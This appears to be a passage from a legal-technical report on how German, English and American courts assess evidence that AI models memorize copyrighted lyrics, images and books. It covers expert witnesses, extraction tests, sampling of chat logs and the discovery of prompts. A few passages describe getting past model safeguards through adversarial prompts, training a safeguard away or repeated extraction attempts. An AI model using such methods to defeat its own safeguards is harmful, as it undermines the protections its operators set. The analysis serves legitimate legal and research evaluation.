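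How much picking the best recording weakens the evidence of presence depends on how likely a coincidence is. Let q be the probability that a single recording resembles the original that closely by chance. The formula for repeated extraction runs then also gives the probability of at least one such coincidence among many recordings. For the 352 recordings of "Atemlos", that probability is about one in 2,800 if q is one in a million, so picking the best recording weakens the evidence little. If q is one in a thousand, the probability is 30%, and the filed recording is weak evidence. If q is one in a hundred, it is 97%. A tester who has made 352 attempts must therefore show a much closer match than one who has made a single attempt.

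For a passage of text, researchers can estimate q from the model's probabilities and from passages outside its training data. Estimating q for a melody is harder, especially if the prompt already contains the lyrics. Suno argued that the words fix the number of syllables, the stresses and the rhythm, and largely dictate the melodic contour. GEMA replied that they affect only which syllables carry the stress. According to Conventus Law's account of the judgment, the court agreed with GEMA that the same words could have very different tunes, and concluded that a matching melody could only have come from the model.

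A control would have tested whether words and style dictate a melody. The lyrics, title and style of a song written after training ended could have been entered 176 times, and listeners could have compared the best of the 352 results with the real tune. If words and style do dictate a melody, the best result should come close. Using the same number of attempts for the control and the disputed song would also have dealt with the selection problem, because each would have had the same number of chances to produce a match by luck.

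Suno also argued that the 338 prompts provoked the outputs. Conventus Law reports that the judges disagreed because they understood steering to mean using suggestive or evaluative prompts to push a model towards a result. Repeating an identical prompt changes neither the input nor the parameters, so the output probabilities stay the same and the repetition doesn't steer the model. This doesn't answer the objection that the outputs were selected, because someone can report only the best of 176 dice rolls without tampering with the dice.

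After ruling out chance and steering, the court held that one output per work was enough. It refused to commission an expert opinion because Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation for the outputs. The second reason looks harsh, since Suno had at least argued that the lyrics in the prompt narrowed the range of possible music. The court evidently did not think this explained the melodies, but an expert with access to the generator could have produced data on whether it did.

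Suno's other technical argument was weaker. It said that its model's parameters had too little space to hold even 1% of the training data, and asked why the small part they could hold would happen to include these six songs. Even if the parameters can't hold most of the training data, they could still hold six famous songs. Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *1984* but little of most other books. The songs' inclusion also needn't be a coincidence, because GEMA chose them. A claimant naturally sues over works for which it has evidence, and hits are likely to appear in the training data many times.

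The filed recordings establish almost nothing about how often striking matches occur. They are consistent with a striking match in only one of the 352 "Atemlos" recordings or in most of them. The prompt counts don't settle the question either, because they may partly reflect when GEMA's testers chose to stop. Someone would have to assess all 676 recordings by a fixed standard to estimate a rate, preferably without knowing which side had submitted them.

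The number of attempts did matter to one part of the case. GEMA had first asked the court to find that Suno made the songs available to the public, which in copyright law means that people can get them at a time and place of their choosing. The court rejected that claim because of the 176 prompts, since a song that takes so many attempts is hardly available on demand. It instead granted GEMA's fallback request, under the broader right of communication to the public. In the OpenAI case, where a few plain questions had been enough, the same chamber had found that the lyrics were available on demand. Outputs that take many attempts to produce can therefore prove that a model contains a work, while also showing that users can't readily get it out.

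### The main criticisms

Several commentators think the judges in the OpenAI case were too easily convinced. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part blog commentary, objects that the court accepted curated screenshots and seemingly simple prompts as sufficient proof. Unreported failures don't weaken a long, accurate passage as proof that the lyrics are in the weights. But the court never learned how many attempts each screenshot took, so it couldn't judge how often users got lyrics. Requiring the party that runs a test to log and disclose every attempt would take little effort and remove most of this objection.

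The second part of the Wolters Kluwer commentary argues that such evidence mainly shows that users can induce unlawful outputs from a neutral tool with very specific prompts. It proposes that developers take reasonable precautions, such as using filters and removing duplicates from training data, and that users be primarily responsible for the output. This description fits the Suno case better than the OpenAI case, because GEMA had to enter complete lyrics to get its music from Suno but only a title to get its lyrics from OpenAI. In either case, the argument is about who should be liable, and a user who asks for a song may be to blame for the copy in the output without having put the song into the weights.

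Others object on legal grounds to calling memorized text a copy. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to memorization that was only incidental to training. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive directly should count as reproduction. The court replied that EU law covers reproduction by any means and in any form, and that an MP3 file also needs a device before anyone can hear it. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticizes the term "storage" but considers it uncontroversial that models can memorize training data. On its view, what matters is that a model can reproduce the work.

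The judgment is narrower than some of the alarm about it suggests. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out that training can still fall under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining if it does not lead to memorization. The London court's different ruling that month, in Getty's case against Stability AI, was partly due to the evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the two courts had markedly different evidence on how prompts could bring out training works, as well as different laws to apply.

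A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how often the Munich method gives a wrong answer. No one tested it on songs that the models were known not to contain. It probably produces very few false positives when the passages are long and accurate, and more when they are shorter or the judges accept looser resemblance. It would also miss many works that a model does contain, since a filter on the chatbot would have left GEMA without the screenshots it filed as evidence. Claimants with less famous works, or facing better-guarded products, can't rely on this method.

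### When the text may have come from somewhere else

The Munich judges didn't have to work out where the matching text came from, because both developers had trained on the works in question and GEMA had ruled out web search in its tests of ChatGPT. The source was less clear in a case that the Indian news agency ANI brought in the Delhi High Court. OpenAI pointed to articles that ANI had published after training ended. If the chatbot reproduces one of these, it must have retrieved the text, so even a perfect match doesn't show that the weights contain the article. This doesn't rule out that the model memorized older articles.

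The Delhi court had appointed two friends of the court, or *amici curiae*, who are advisers independent of the parties. Their independence protects a court from paid advocacy, but they can still disagree, as these two did. They assist with argument and do not normally run tests. In its interim ruling of 24 July 2026, the court left memorization for trial. An interim ruling comes before the parties have fully tested the evidence, so this one can look indecisive next to the Munich judgments. A provisional finding on whether the articles were in the model would have been hard to justify when there was still a dispute about how they had reached the outputs.

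The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering a similar problem. A Hungarian publisher of news websites, Like Company, sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged caution.

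Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of the Court's press release, he recommended that the judges reject the two questions about training as inadmissible, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. The chatbot can also retrieve news from the web as it answers. He considers that this reuse may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, which a court can decide without knowing anything about the model's weights.

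Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses training, including the trained model itself, but he calls these matters hypothetical and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. One such view, reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, is that the exception for text and data mining usually covers training on protected works. The Munich chamber had held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the model after training, so a judgment on this point could matter a great deal to OpenAI. The Court often follows its Advocates General but does not have to, and if it follows Szpunar it will not need to answer the training questions. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

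Neither Munich judgment settles German law. The Bavarian court database lists an appeal in the OpenAI case at the Munich Higher Regional Court, without a decision date. The Suno judgment is a first-instance ruling that GEMA can enforce only provisionally, and only if it provides security. An appeal court can take a different view of what counts as a copy, but it has less freedom to revisit the facts. German appeal judges normally start from the lower court's findings, reopen them only if something specific casts doubt on them, and admit new evidence only under narrow conditions. A developer that doesn't present a proper control test at the first trial may therefore be unable to introduce one on appeal.

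## Experts called by the parties

The Munich judges worked from screenshots, exhibits and written submissions. English and American courts rely much more on experts whom the two sides choose, instruct and pay. In a dispute about a model, this brings in people who know how to test one. But each side looks for an expert whose opinion will help its case, and the court usually doesn't hear from the experts that side rejected.

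### A duty in England, a filter in the United States

In England, under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying them. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert. Experts must disclose the substance of their instructions and, where specialists hold a range of opinions, summarize the range and explain their own position. Since *Jones v Kaney* (2011), clients have been able to sue their own experts for negligence. In most civil cases, a judge sitting without a jury decides how much weight an opinion deserves and has to give reasons.

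In an American federal court, a jury may decide the facts, so the judge first filters what it hears. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialized knowledge will help to decide a fact in issue;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
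4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The *Daubert* decision gave judges some factors for assessing an expert's method: whether it is testable, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's screening role to engineers and other technical experts.

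The passage-by-passage memorization test, run with thousands of control passages, should do fairly well under this rule. Another expert can repeat it, and the controls give a false-alarm rate, though opponents can challenge the choice of controls. An expert who offered only the best of several hundred outputs would have more trouble meeting the second and third requirements. Meeting the rule only allows a jury to hear the opinion, and two experts who contradict each other can both meet it.

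### Two professors who agreed

Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in the High Court of England and Wales in January 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard the case in June 2025 and ruled on 4 November. Each side called one technical expert, according to the judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty called Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in detecting manipulated images. Stability called Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who created the U-Net, a network design that Stable Diffusion uses.

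Brox had also worked part-time for Amazon Web Services, whose computers were used to train the model. Neither side criticized the other's expert, and the judge found both clear and helpful. She agreed with Getty that Stability's lawyers had failed to show Brox some evidence that could have been relevant to his opinions, but did not think this undermined those opinions.

The professors hardly disagreed. They signed a joint statement of what they accepted, and when the judge asked for a list of remaining disagreements, they produced a document that mostly recorded further agreement. Near the end of the trial, they wrote a shared technical primer, again at her request. She found no substantive conflict between them on the issues left in dispute.

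The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". They also agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to a training image, which they called memorized, and images derived partly or wholly from one. According to their primer, a network can use most of its weights to learn general patterns and some to memorize individual items, probably mainly because the training data contain duplicates.

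Brox added a calculation that nobody challenged. LAION-5B, a dataset used in training, takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. The weights are therefore about 64,000 times smaller than the dataset and cannot store every training image.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't show that the weights store no images. LAION-5B lists more than five billion images, and one part in 64,000 of that is still tens of thousands of images at the average file size. Suno's similar argument about storage space failed in Munich. The calculation is good evidence that the weights don't store the dataset wholesale, but very weak evidence about whether they store any particular photograph.

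### How the judge reached "does not store"

Getty started with a much broader case. It dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing images, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. Its database right claim ended with the other two. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) adds that Getty had trouble proving that the weights had copied or stored its works.

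The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. British law forbids anyone to import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training a model involves copying photographs, so training one in Britain without permission would infringe copyright, and a model trained that way abroad and then imported is therefore an infringing copy. This argument didn't depend on what the finished weights contained, and Getty expressly did not claim that they contained any of its photographs.

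The theory was attractive to a claimant with millions of images because it would have covered all of them without testing any. It also gave the judge an agreed fact, and she noted no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works through over-exposure or that any output derived from one.

On the law, she accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model could qualify as one. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained the work at some point, however briefly. She relied on a 2004 case about Sony's games, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. On the facts before her, Stable Diffusion had never held a copy. She concluded that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training.

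That sentence did not result from an examination, although lawyers for AI developers can quote it as if it had. The experts had agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of *billions* of images, and also that some images can be memorized. The stronger claim, that the weights do not store any images, came from Getty's own position. The evidence included examples of allegedly infringing output, but the judge had no reason to compare them with the originals once Getty abandoned its claim about output.

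Getty did better where it relied on outputs. Some generated pictures carried distorted versions of its watermarks, and Getty won part of its trade mark claim on a limited number of them. This is consistent with what the experts agreed about repetition, since Getty watermarks every picture it displays online, while a given photograph may appear in the training data only once.

### Why London and Munich differed

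| | Munich, *GEMA v OpenAI* | London, *Getty v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Do the weights reproduce the lyrics, in any form? | Is the imported model an infringing copy, which must at some point have contained a copy? |
| Model | Text generator | Image generator |
| Training on the works | Not disputed for nine lyrics | Not disputed for 17 sample works |
| Position on storage | GEMA said the weights held the lyrics; OpenAI denied it | Getty did not allege storage |
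| Evidence of memorization of the works in dispute | Screenshots of the lyrics | None, by the judge's account |

Getty's position on storage is enough to explain the result, because even a judge who agreed with the Munich chamber on every point would have had no storage claim to uphold.

The legal tests differ less than the outcomes suggest. British law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and Smith read this broadly enough to cover cloud storage. A claimant who proved that a model had memorized a photograph could use Smith's reasoning to argue that the model was an infringing copy, though she did not have to decide whether that argument would succeed. One difference is that the Munich chamber relied on comparisons to MP3 and JPEG files, while Smith found the analogies offered to her controversial and of no real help.

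The type of model matters mainly because it affects how hard memorization would have been to prove. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption and found roughly a hundred near-copies. This shows that image generators do memorize, but the researchers extracted only about one in 3,500 pictures, even though they had chosen pictures that were likely to be memorized. GEMA had nine well-known songs whose lyrics appear all over the web, while Getty would have had to search a huge catalogue for the few photographs, if any, that the model had memorized.

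Mondaq reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Her order also records that Getty withdrew its primary copyright claim at the very end and that the court did not rule on it. In *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, Tobitt (2025) quotes her view that the point of law has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

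The appeal is about what "making" an infringing copy means. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) argues that Smith read the statute too narrowly. It compares training to baking a cake, where the ingredients are part of the making even though nobody can get them back out. It adds that Getty can't appeal on storage because it never alleged storage at the trial. So whichever side wins, the appeal won't decide whether Stable Diffusion has memorized any of Getty's photographs.

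### Fifty words from Llama

American judges have had more technical evidence on this point, though they were deciding a different legal question. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for copying their books to train Llama. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. He granted summary judgment, which avoids a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.

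One part of the fair use test concerns harm to the market for the original work. The authors suing Meta argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, and that Meta had damaged their ability to sell licences for AI training. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quotes the judge calling both arguments "clear losers". On the first, the expert evidence was that no Llama model would produce more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, even with "adversarial" prompts designed to extract training data. The authors' own expert testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Because both experts broadly agreed, the court had little to decide on this point.

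For Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the courtroom evidence agrees with the study by Cooper and colleagues, who found only 0.4% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B at the 1% threshold. In a novel of 100,000 words, that would be about 400 words in scattered pieces. The researchers could extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the same model, but J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

The two figures also measure different things, so both could be true even for *Harry Potter*. Meta's fifty words are a limit on a single output, while coverage adds up many passages of about 38 words from across a book. A model could therefore reproduce 90% of a novel in 38-word pieces without exceeding fifty words in any output. Before relying on such a limit, a court should find out how long a continuation the expert allowed, because a test that stops after 38 words can't find a longer match.

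A statement about what "Llama" memorized needs a version number, because Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B did. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) notes that Meta also "post-trained" its models to keep them from memorizing and outputting certain text. Such training can suppress an output without removing the text from the weights, so a result from a post-trained model shouldn't be used in place of one from the base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

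Fifty words is also a lot if the question is whether the weights contain a passage. The Munich court accepted 15 words of "Männer" together with OpenAI's admission about training. A match near Meta's limit could have proved that Llama had memorized that passage and still been far too short to replace the book in the market. Chhabria had to decide only the market question.

The judge tied his decision to the evidence the authors had gathered. Sookman (2025) quotes the passage in which the judge found "no meaningful evidence" of market dilution and ruled for Meta "on this record". Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of machine-written books could reduce sales of the originals. Authors with more heavily memorized books, or better evidence of lost sales, could get a different result.

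### A witness who asked ChatGPT

In 2026 the parties to another Californian case, the Mosaic litigation, disputed whether a witness had used a method at all. Authors in the case accuse the software company Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic of copying their books to develop language models. Judge Charles Breyer let the claims go ahead in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The case is one of only a handful of American AI copyright suits to have reached summary judgment, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

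According to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026), the defendants told the judge that a proposed witness had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and then parroted the answers. They argued that this did not make him an expert, given the limitations of language models. This is the defendants' account, and the witness may have done more than they describe. A brief supporting their motion for summary judgment, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and the industry group Chamber of Progress, gives the hearing date as 30 October 2026.

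If the description is accurate, the objection is strong. ChatGPT has no access to the weights of another company's model unless someone gives it a tool for running that model. When asked whether that model memorized a novel, it produces a plausible answer from its own training and the prompt. Unless the witness first asked ChatGPT the same questions about models with known contents, the method has no known error rate, and a confident "yes" adds nothing to the evidence.

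An expert might reasonably use a chatbot in other ways, such as to write the program that runs an extraction test. The evidence would then be the program, the disputed model's outputs and the controls, and the other side could check all of these without trusting the chatbot.

This kind of checking requires access to the prompts, and one American court has ordered an expert's side to hand them over. The case involves the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, and does not concern what AI models contain. The team working for CLF's expert had used AI prompts to narrow down a large collection of the defendants' documents. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that on 18 May a magistrate judge held that this selection process was part of the expert's methodology, which is "fair ground for discovery". An agreement protecting the expert's notes and drafts did not clearly cover prompts.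 CLF filed an objection on 2 June.

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting a machine's output without an expert to testify about it. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, a judge could admit such output only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee published the text in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule still needs approval from other bodies and, on the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

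Rule 707 would not have settled the Mosaic dispute, because the plaintiffs offered a human witness, whose testimony Rule 702 already covers. The rule would matter more if a claimant filed a chatbot's statement about a model's contents as an exhibit. Judges would still have to decide for themselves whether the machine's method was reliable.

### What hiring does to an expert's opinion

Both systems assume that an expert paid by one side can still give an independent answer. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same files on sex offenders, and randomly led each to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Each expert met a lawyer briefly and then scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

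Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap for a single offender was about 0.85 standard deviations, on a psychopathy checklist that requires considerable judgment. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side had no effect. The gaps were smaller on the second instrument, which is based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

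Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the difference can't be due to lawyers picking sympathetic experts. In real litigation, that selection happens as well. But assessing psychopathy is not much like measuring a token's probability, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with machine learning researchers. The closest parallel is probably in the choices an expert makes before and after the measurement: the length of the prefix, the number of attempts, the threshold and which result to put first. Choices like these separate the high and low figures for *The Da Vinci Code*, and an expert can prefer either figure without lying. The effect was smaller on the more factual instrument, which suggests that fixing these choices in advance would reduce the bias, though each side could still choose a sympathetic expert.

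### What judges know about error rates

The American filter depends on judges who can recognize a bad method. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges across the country for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported the gatekeeping role *Daubert* gave them. The researchers also asked the judges to explain the *Daubert* factors, and concluded from their answers that only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation could prove a scientific claim wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rate. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which are easier to judge without statistics.

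The survey is 25 years old and covered state judges, some of whose courts had not adopted *Daubert*. Judges who could not explain a term to a researcher might still apply it correctly after both sides have briefed the point. Even so, the gap is wide, and it matters in disputes about models. A judge told that a memorization test has an error rate of 0.02% needs to understand that this counts only false alarms, not the memorized passages the test misses. Relying on peer review and reputation instead may not help, because opposing experts often share those credentials.

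### The case for cross-examination

Defenders of party experts reply that the opposing side can help the judge find flaws in an expert's evidence. It has a strong motive to find them, an expert who knows where to look, and a lawyer who can question the witness in public. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court listed vigorous cross-examination first among the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". A judge or juror who can't assess a method can still notice when its author can't answer a simple question about it. Defenders also argue that it is only fair to let a party that could lose its business over a technical finding choose its own experts and challenge any expert who testifies against it.

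The Getty trial offers some support. One of Stability's IT specialists had searched for company laptops in the United Kingdom, at a time when the location of training still mattered. Under cross-examination he accepted that his search was flawed. Such an error makes a finding of absence worthless, and the questions that exposed it required no knowledge of neural networks. After hearing one of Stability's research scientists questioned, the judge also decided that he was not a candid witness. She became more confident in Brox because he was willing to accept propositions whether or not they helped Stability.

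An expert may rely on a statement from a witness who never testifies. Stability withdrew its former employee Richard Vencu the day before he was due to testify, although Brox had relied on one of Vencu's statements in his report. Stability's lawyers said that Vencu's evidence concerned only computing resources and that the relevant claim was no longer in the case. His absence made little difference here, but such an absence could matter more in a dispute about memorization. An expert might rely on an engineer's account of how the developer removed duplicates from the training data, and if the engineer never testified, the other side could question only someone who had read the account.

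Cross-examination also works only on points that a party wants to contest. Getty had no reason to press Brox on whether the weights held a few of its photographs, since its case didn't depend on the answer. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' expert had already accepted that Llama could not reproduce much of their books. Even a skilled questioner who contested such a point could show only that a test was too narrow. Someone with access to the model would have to run a wider test to learn what it would find.

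## Access to the model and agreed experiments

What a wider test can find depends on the tester's access. An outsider may have only the public interface, or may also get logs of past conversations, the training data or the model's weights.

| Material | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product outputs a text in response to the prompts tried | Whether the weights lack the text; how often ordinary users receive it |
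| Logs of past use | How often users received the text in the period covered | Whether the weights contain texts that nobody asked for |
| Training data | Whether the developer trained on the work, and on how many copies | Whether the model memorized it |
| Weights | How probable the model makes a given passage, without the product's filters | What users received; which file the words came from |

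Searching the training data comes closest to proving that a model doesn't contain a text, because a model can't memorize a text it wasn't trained on. The search has to be thorough, though, since lyrics missing from one file may appear in another, copied from a fan site.

A tester can demonstrate a capability through the public interface, but if the model refuses a task, the tester may not know whether the model couldn't do it or a safeguard stopped it. Someone with the weights can train the safeguard away and try again. Testing claims about internal representations requires the activations, which public interfaces don't normally provide.

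American courts settle most of these questions in discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand evidence from the other.

### How many conversations are enough

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of infringing copyright in the lyrics of about 500 songs. Anthropic held six months of users' prompts and Claude's outputs, from September 2023 to March 2024, which were too many to search in full. In her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (March 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required both a random sample of all the records and keyword searches for the songs in the lawsuit. For songs with distinctive titles, Anthropic had to find records in which "lyrics" appeared within twenty words of the title. Anthropic had proposed five words, and the publishers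 had first wanted every record that contained both terms.

A random sample shows how common something is. The formula for repeated extraction runs gives the size needed to see it at all: an event that occurs in one record in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among about 300,000 random records. But one sighting says very little about the rate. To estimate a small rate p to within a margin m, expressed as a share of p, at 95% confidence, the sample must contain about

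n = 1.96² ÷ (p × m²) records.

By May 2025, when the court issued its *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the two sides had agreed on 95% confidence and on an expected rate of six relevant records in 100,000. They still disagreed about the margin, which changes the sample size enormously:

| Margin of error | Position | Records needed | Relevant records expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Anthropic's proposal | 1.0 million | 60 |
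| 11.3% | The court's choice | 5.0 million | 300 |
| 5% | The publishers' proposal | 25.6 million | 1,540 |

The publishers asked for 24.5 million records, arguing that a sample of that size would capture infrequent as well as frequent events, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol* (2025).

When van Keulen questioned the experts, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error as wide as 25% and Anthropic's accepted margins as narrow as 10%, so any sample between 1.0 and 6.4 million records would have satisfied both. She chose 5 million. Statistics could not determine the right size within that range, because that depends on how much precision is worth the expense.

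A mistake by Anthropic's expert also influenced the decision. Her declaration cited an article with a false title and false authors, which Claude had invented while formatting the reference. Because the link led to the real article, van Keulen struck out only one paragraph, but she said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. A federal court in Minnesota went further when it ruled on an injunction, excluding the testimony of an expert who had cited two nonexistent articles, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*.

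The court could expect 300 relevant records in its sample, which is fewer than one per song even if every record concerned a song in the lawsuit. The sample can therefore support an estimate for lyrics in general but not for a single song such as "Uptown Funk". The keyword searches are better for single songs, though they miss any user who asked for "the words" of a song. The random sample can be used to estimate how much the searches miss. If it contained fifty outputs with lyrics from the disputed songs and the search terms would have caught forty of them, the searches probably miss about a fifth of such outputs.

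Half the sample had to come from the 27 days before the lawsuit began and half from the 156 days after. This helps in comparing the two periods, but anyone estimating a rate for the whole six months must weight each half by the number of records in its period.

The March order also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the full dataset. Other judges could usefully include the same term, because otherwise a developer could wait for the results and challenge the sample only if they were unfavourable.

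### The prompts that failed

Some of the records came from the publishers' own investigators. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), from a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports Anthropic's argument that the publishers' agents had prompted many of the outputs the publishers complained about. Anthropic therefore wanted to see the failed prompts as well as the successful ones.

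American law protects work product, the materials that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in which the authors suing OpenAI refused to hand over the prompts that did not support their claims. The judge held that the prompts revealed how the authors' lawyers thought about questioning ChatGPT. Judge Van Keulen followed that decision in May 2025. The publishers had disclosed the 4,659 prompts and outputs they relied on, and she let them withhold the rest.

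She then gradually changed course. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports that in the autumn she ordered the publishers to say how many of the prompts in a set of 15,000 records were theirs, how many had produced lyrics and how many had triggered Claude's safeguards or otherwise failed. By December, the publishers planned to call witnesses who would testify that they could still get lyrics after Anthropic had added safeguards, with prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she ordered the publishers to disclose every prompt their investigators and client witnesses had used after the lawsuit began. She reasoned that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent "discover the denominator". She required only counts for the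 investigation before the lawsuit.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) approves of the ruling, pointing out that an investigator who succeeds with 1% of prompts has shown something different from one who succeeds with all of them. But the ruling leaves a gap, because investigators must disclose prompts that lawyers wrote for them, while prompts that the lawyers ran themselves remain protected. A failed prompt is the same evidence about Claude whoever ran it, so a party that expects awkward results has a reason to let its lawyers do the testing.

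The same question has been open for much longer in the news publishers' case against OpenAI. The New York Times's complaint (2023) included an exhibit of a hundred examples in which GPT-4 was given a short snippet from the opening of a Times article and continued it largely verbatim. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and that getting the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts", a bug and deceptive prompts (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accuses the New York Times of Hacking ChatGPT*). The Times said that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024). Two years later, OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts,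 Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, because a short prompt may work only once in several hundred attempts. A neutral tester could have measured how often the prompts worked in an afternoon, by running each of the hundred published prompts a thousand times on the GPT-4 version that the Times had used. But OpenAI promised to fix the bug, and running the same prompts after the fix would only show whether the fix worked.

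Experts who use AI in their own work now face similar demands, such as the order to disclose prompts in the Conservation Law Foundation's case. The foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had disclosed some search terms, and the foundation said nothing else existed. According to Mayer Brown, the judge doubted this because Oreskes's research assistant had mentioned prompts in a declaration. By 10 June 2026, the district court had suspended the order while it considered the foundation's objection. Whatever happens to the order, an expert who keeps no record of prompts takes a risk. Greenberg Traurig describes a New York trust dispute in which a witness had checked his calculations with a chatbot and could not remember what he had asked it. The court rejected his valuation as unreliable.

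### Twenty million chats and a room in San Francisco

The news publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, then asked for 120 million and later accepted 20 million. They picked the conversations from a list of metadata, without seeing the contents. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million. In its brief to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 in the sample. It offered to find these with search terms and by matching short strings of words, and to describe the rest with automatic classifiers. It argued that removing names from a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status does not make it less private.

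Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Wang considered the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Three safeguards satisfied her on privacy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs.

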